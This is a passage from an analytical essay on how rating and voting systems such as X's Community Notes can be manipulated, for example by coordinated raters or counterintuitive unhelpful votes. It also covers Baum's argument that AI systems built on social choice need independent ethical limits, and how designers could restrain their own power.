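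Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. In the simplified model, the algorithm fits a line to the ratings across the scale of viewpoints, and $i_n$ depends on the line's height at the centre. Suppose ten users at +0.5 rate a note helpful, giving it an $i_n$ of 0.21. If one user at +1 then rates it unhelpful, the line drops at that end and rises at the centre, which raises the score to 0.42 and puts the note over the threshold.

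These results come from past ratings and cover only the core algorithm. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes together, and holds some notes back while it collects more ratings. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and they report that X has since deployed measures against this attack. X publishes the code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, which made the study possible but also helps attackers estimate where the algorithm places accounts and notes.

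Blocking a note may be easier than promoting one. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations in which coordinated raters completely suppressed the helpful notes they targeted and left other notes largely unaffected. Between 5% and 20% of raters were enough to completely degrade the algorithm, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and how strongly they favoured their own side.

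The requirement also keeps out many notes that nobody has attacked. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, 7.9% of about 1.85 million notes had the status "helpful", while 88.1% still needed more ratings. Many of these may have had too few raters, but a view that only one side holds would fail however many people rated it. That may suit a fact-checking service, which can leave a post without a note. But when a city has to decide what to do with its square and no plan wins support from both sides, the square stays as it is, which favors the residents who want no change.

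Agreement between two camps can also overlook a third group. X uses a single scale of viewpoints for practical reasons. A city's main division might be between drivers and cyclists, with both camps liking a plan that includes a flight of steps. Residents who use wheelchairs are spread across both camps, so the algorithm would count the plan as broadly supported even though they can't use it.

### Setting limits that no vote can override

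Each of these defences requires deciding which influences on the result are legitimate. Baum argues that a system built on society's values needs a separate ethical standard for this decision. Deriving that standard from the combined values would be circular, as would deriving the rules on standing, measurement and aggregation from them.

He offers three tests as a starting point. Under the first, a manipulation may be good or bad because an existing social choice process, such as a democratic legislature, supports or opposes it. Under the second, it may be good or bad because it improves or worsens the rules on standing, measurement or aggregation. Under the third, it may be good or bad according to an ethical theory that does not depend on what society thinks. The campaign for women's suffrage passes the second test because it gave standing to people who should have had it. Fake accounts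 and filters that remove sincere dissenters fail that test.

Baum uses killing to show why the second test is not enough. If only living adults have standing, killing opponents breaks no rule of the social choice process, since the dead no longer count. It is wrong by the first test where a democratic process has outlawed murder. In an authoritarian country whose laws don't come from such a process, it is wrong only by the third test. Baum concludes that AI ethics should not rely on social choice alone.

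One of his proposals is a hybrid in which an AI system would aim mainly to maximise people's total wellbeing, as they experience it, but follow society's choice wherever doing so would not significantly reduce that total. For the town square, the city might exclude any plan that would seriously harm some residents and let people vote on the rest. Someone who forged the vote could still replace the garden with the market, but could not get a seriously harmful plan built. This reduces the damage from false data without anyone having to identify which data is false.

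It also gives an attacker another target. Baum acknowledges that designers, or outsiders who influence them, could manipulate any ethical framework, and that someone could manipulate a system based on wellbeing by altering beings' capacity for experience. If the system uses people's ratings to learn what harms them, false ratings could distort the limit itself.

One objection to such limits is that they give power to the designers. Avoiding this is one of the main attractions of social choice, because designers may not want to impose their own values on everyone else. Baum does not address the objection directly, but his argument implies that designers already have this power, because before any vote they must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. If several rules are defensible, a designer can pick the one that favours their own preferred outcome. Baum compares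 the result to a sham election, which makes a decision made in advance appear to have public consent.

This answer shows that designers cannot avoid having some power, but giving them more could still be harmful. Limiting harm gives them more power because it rules out some plans whatever residents think, whereas giving each resident one vote leaves every plan open. Coyne's comparison with independent agencies suggests one way to restrain designers. A government can create a body that makes decisions independently of it, and designers could likewise set the rules and then commit to accepting what representative annotators decide within them.

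Designers could also publish the limits so people can argue about them. Residents can object to a published rule that excludes plans without wheelchair access. They are much less likely to hear that someone cleaning the data removed 20% of contributors for disagreeing too often, though that decision may have more effect on which plan the city builds.
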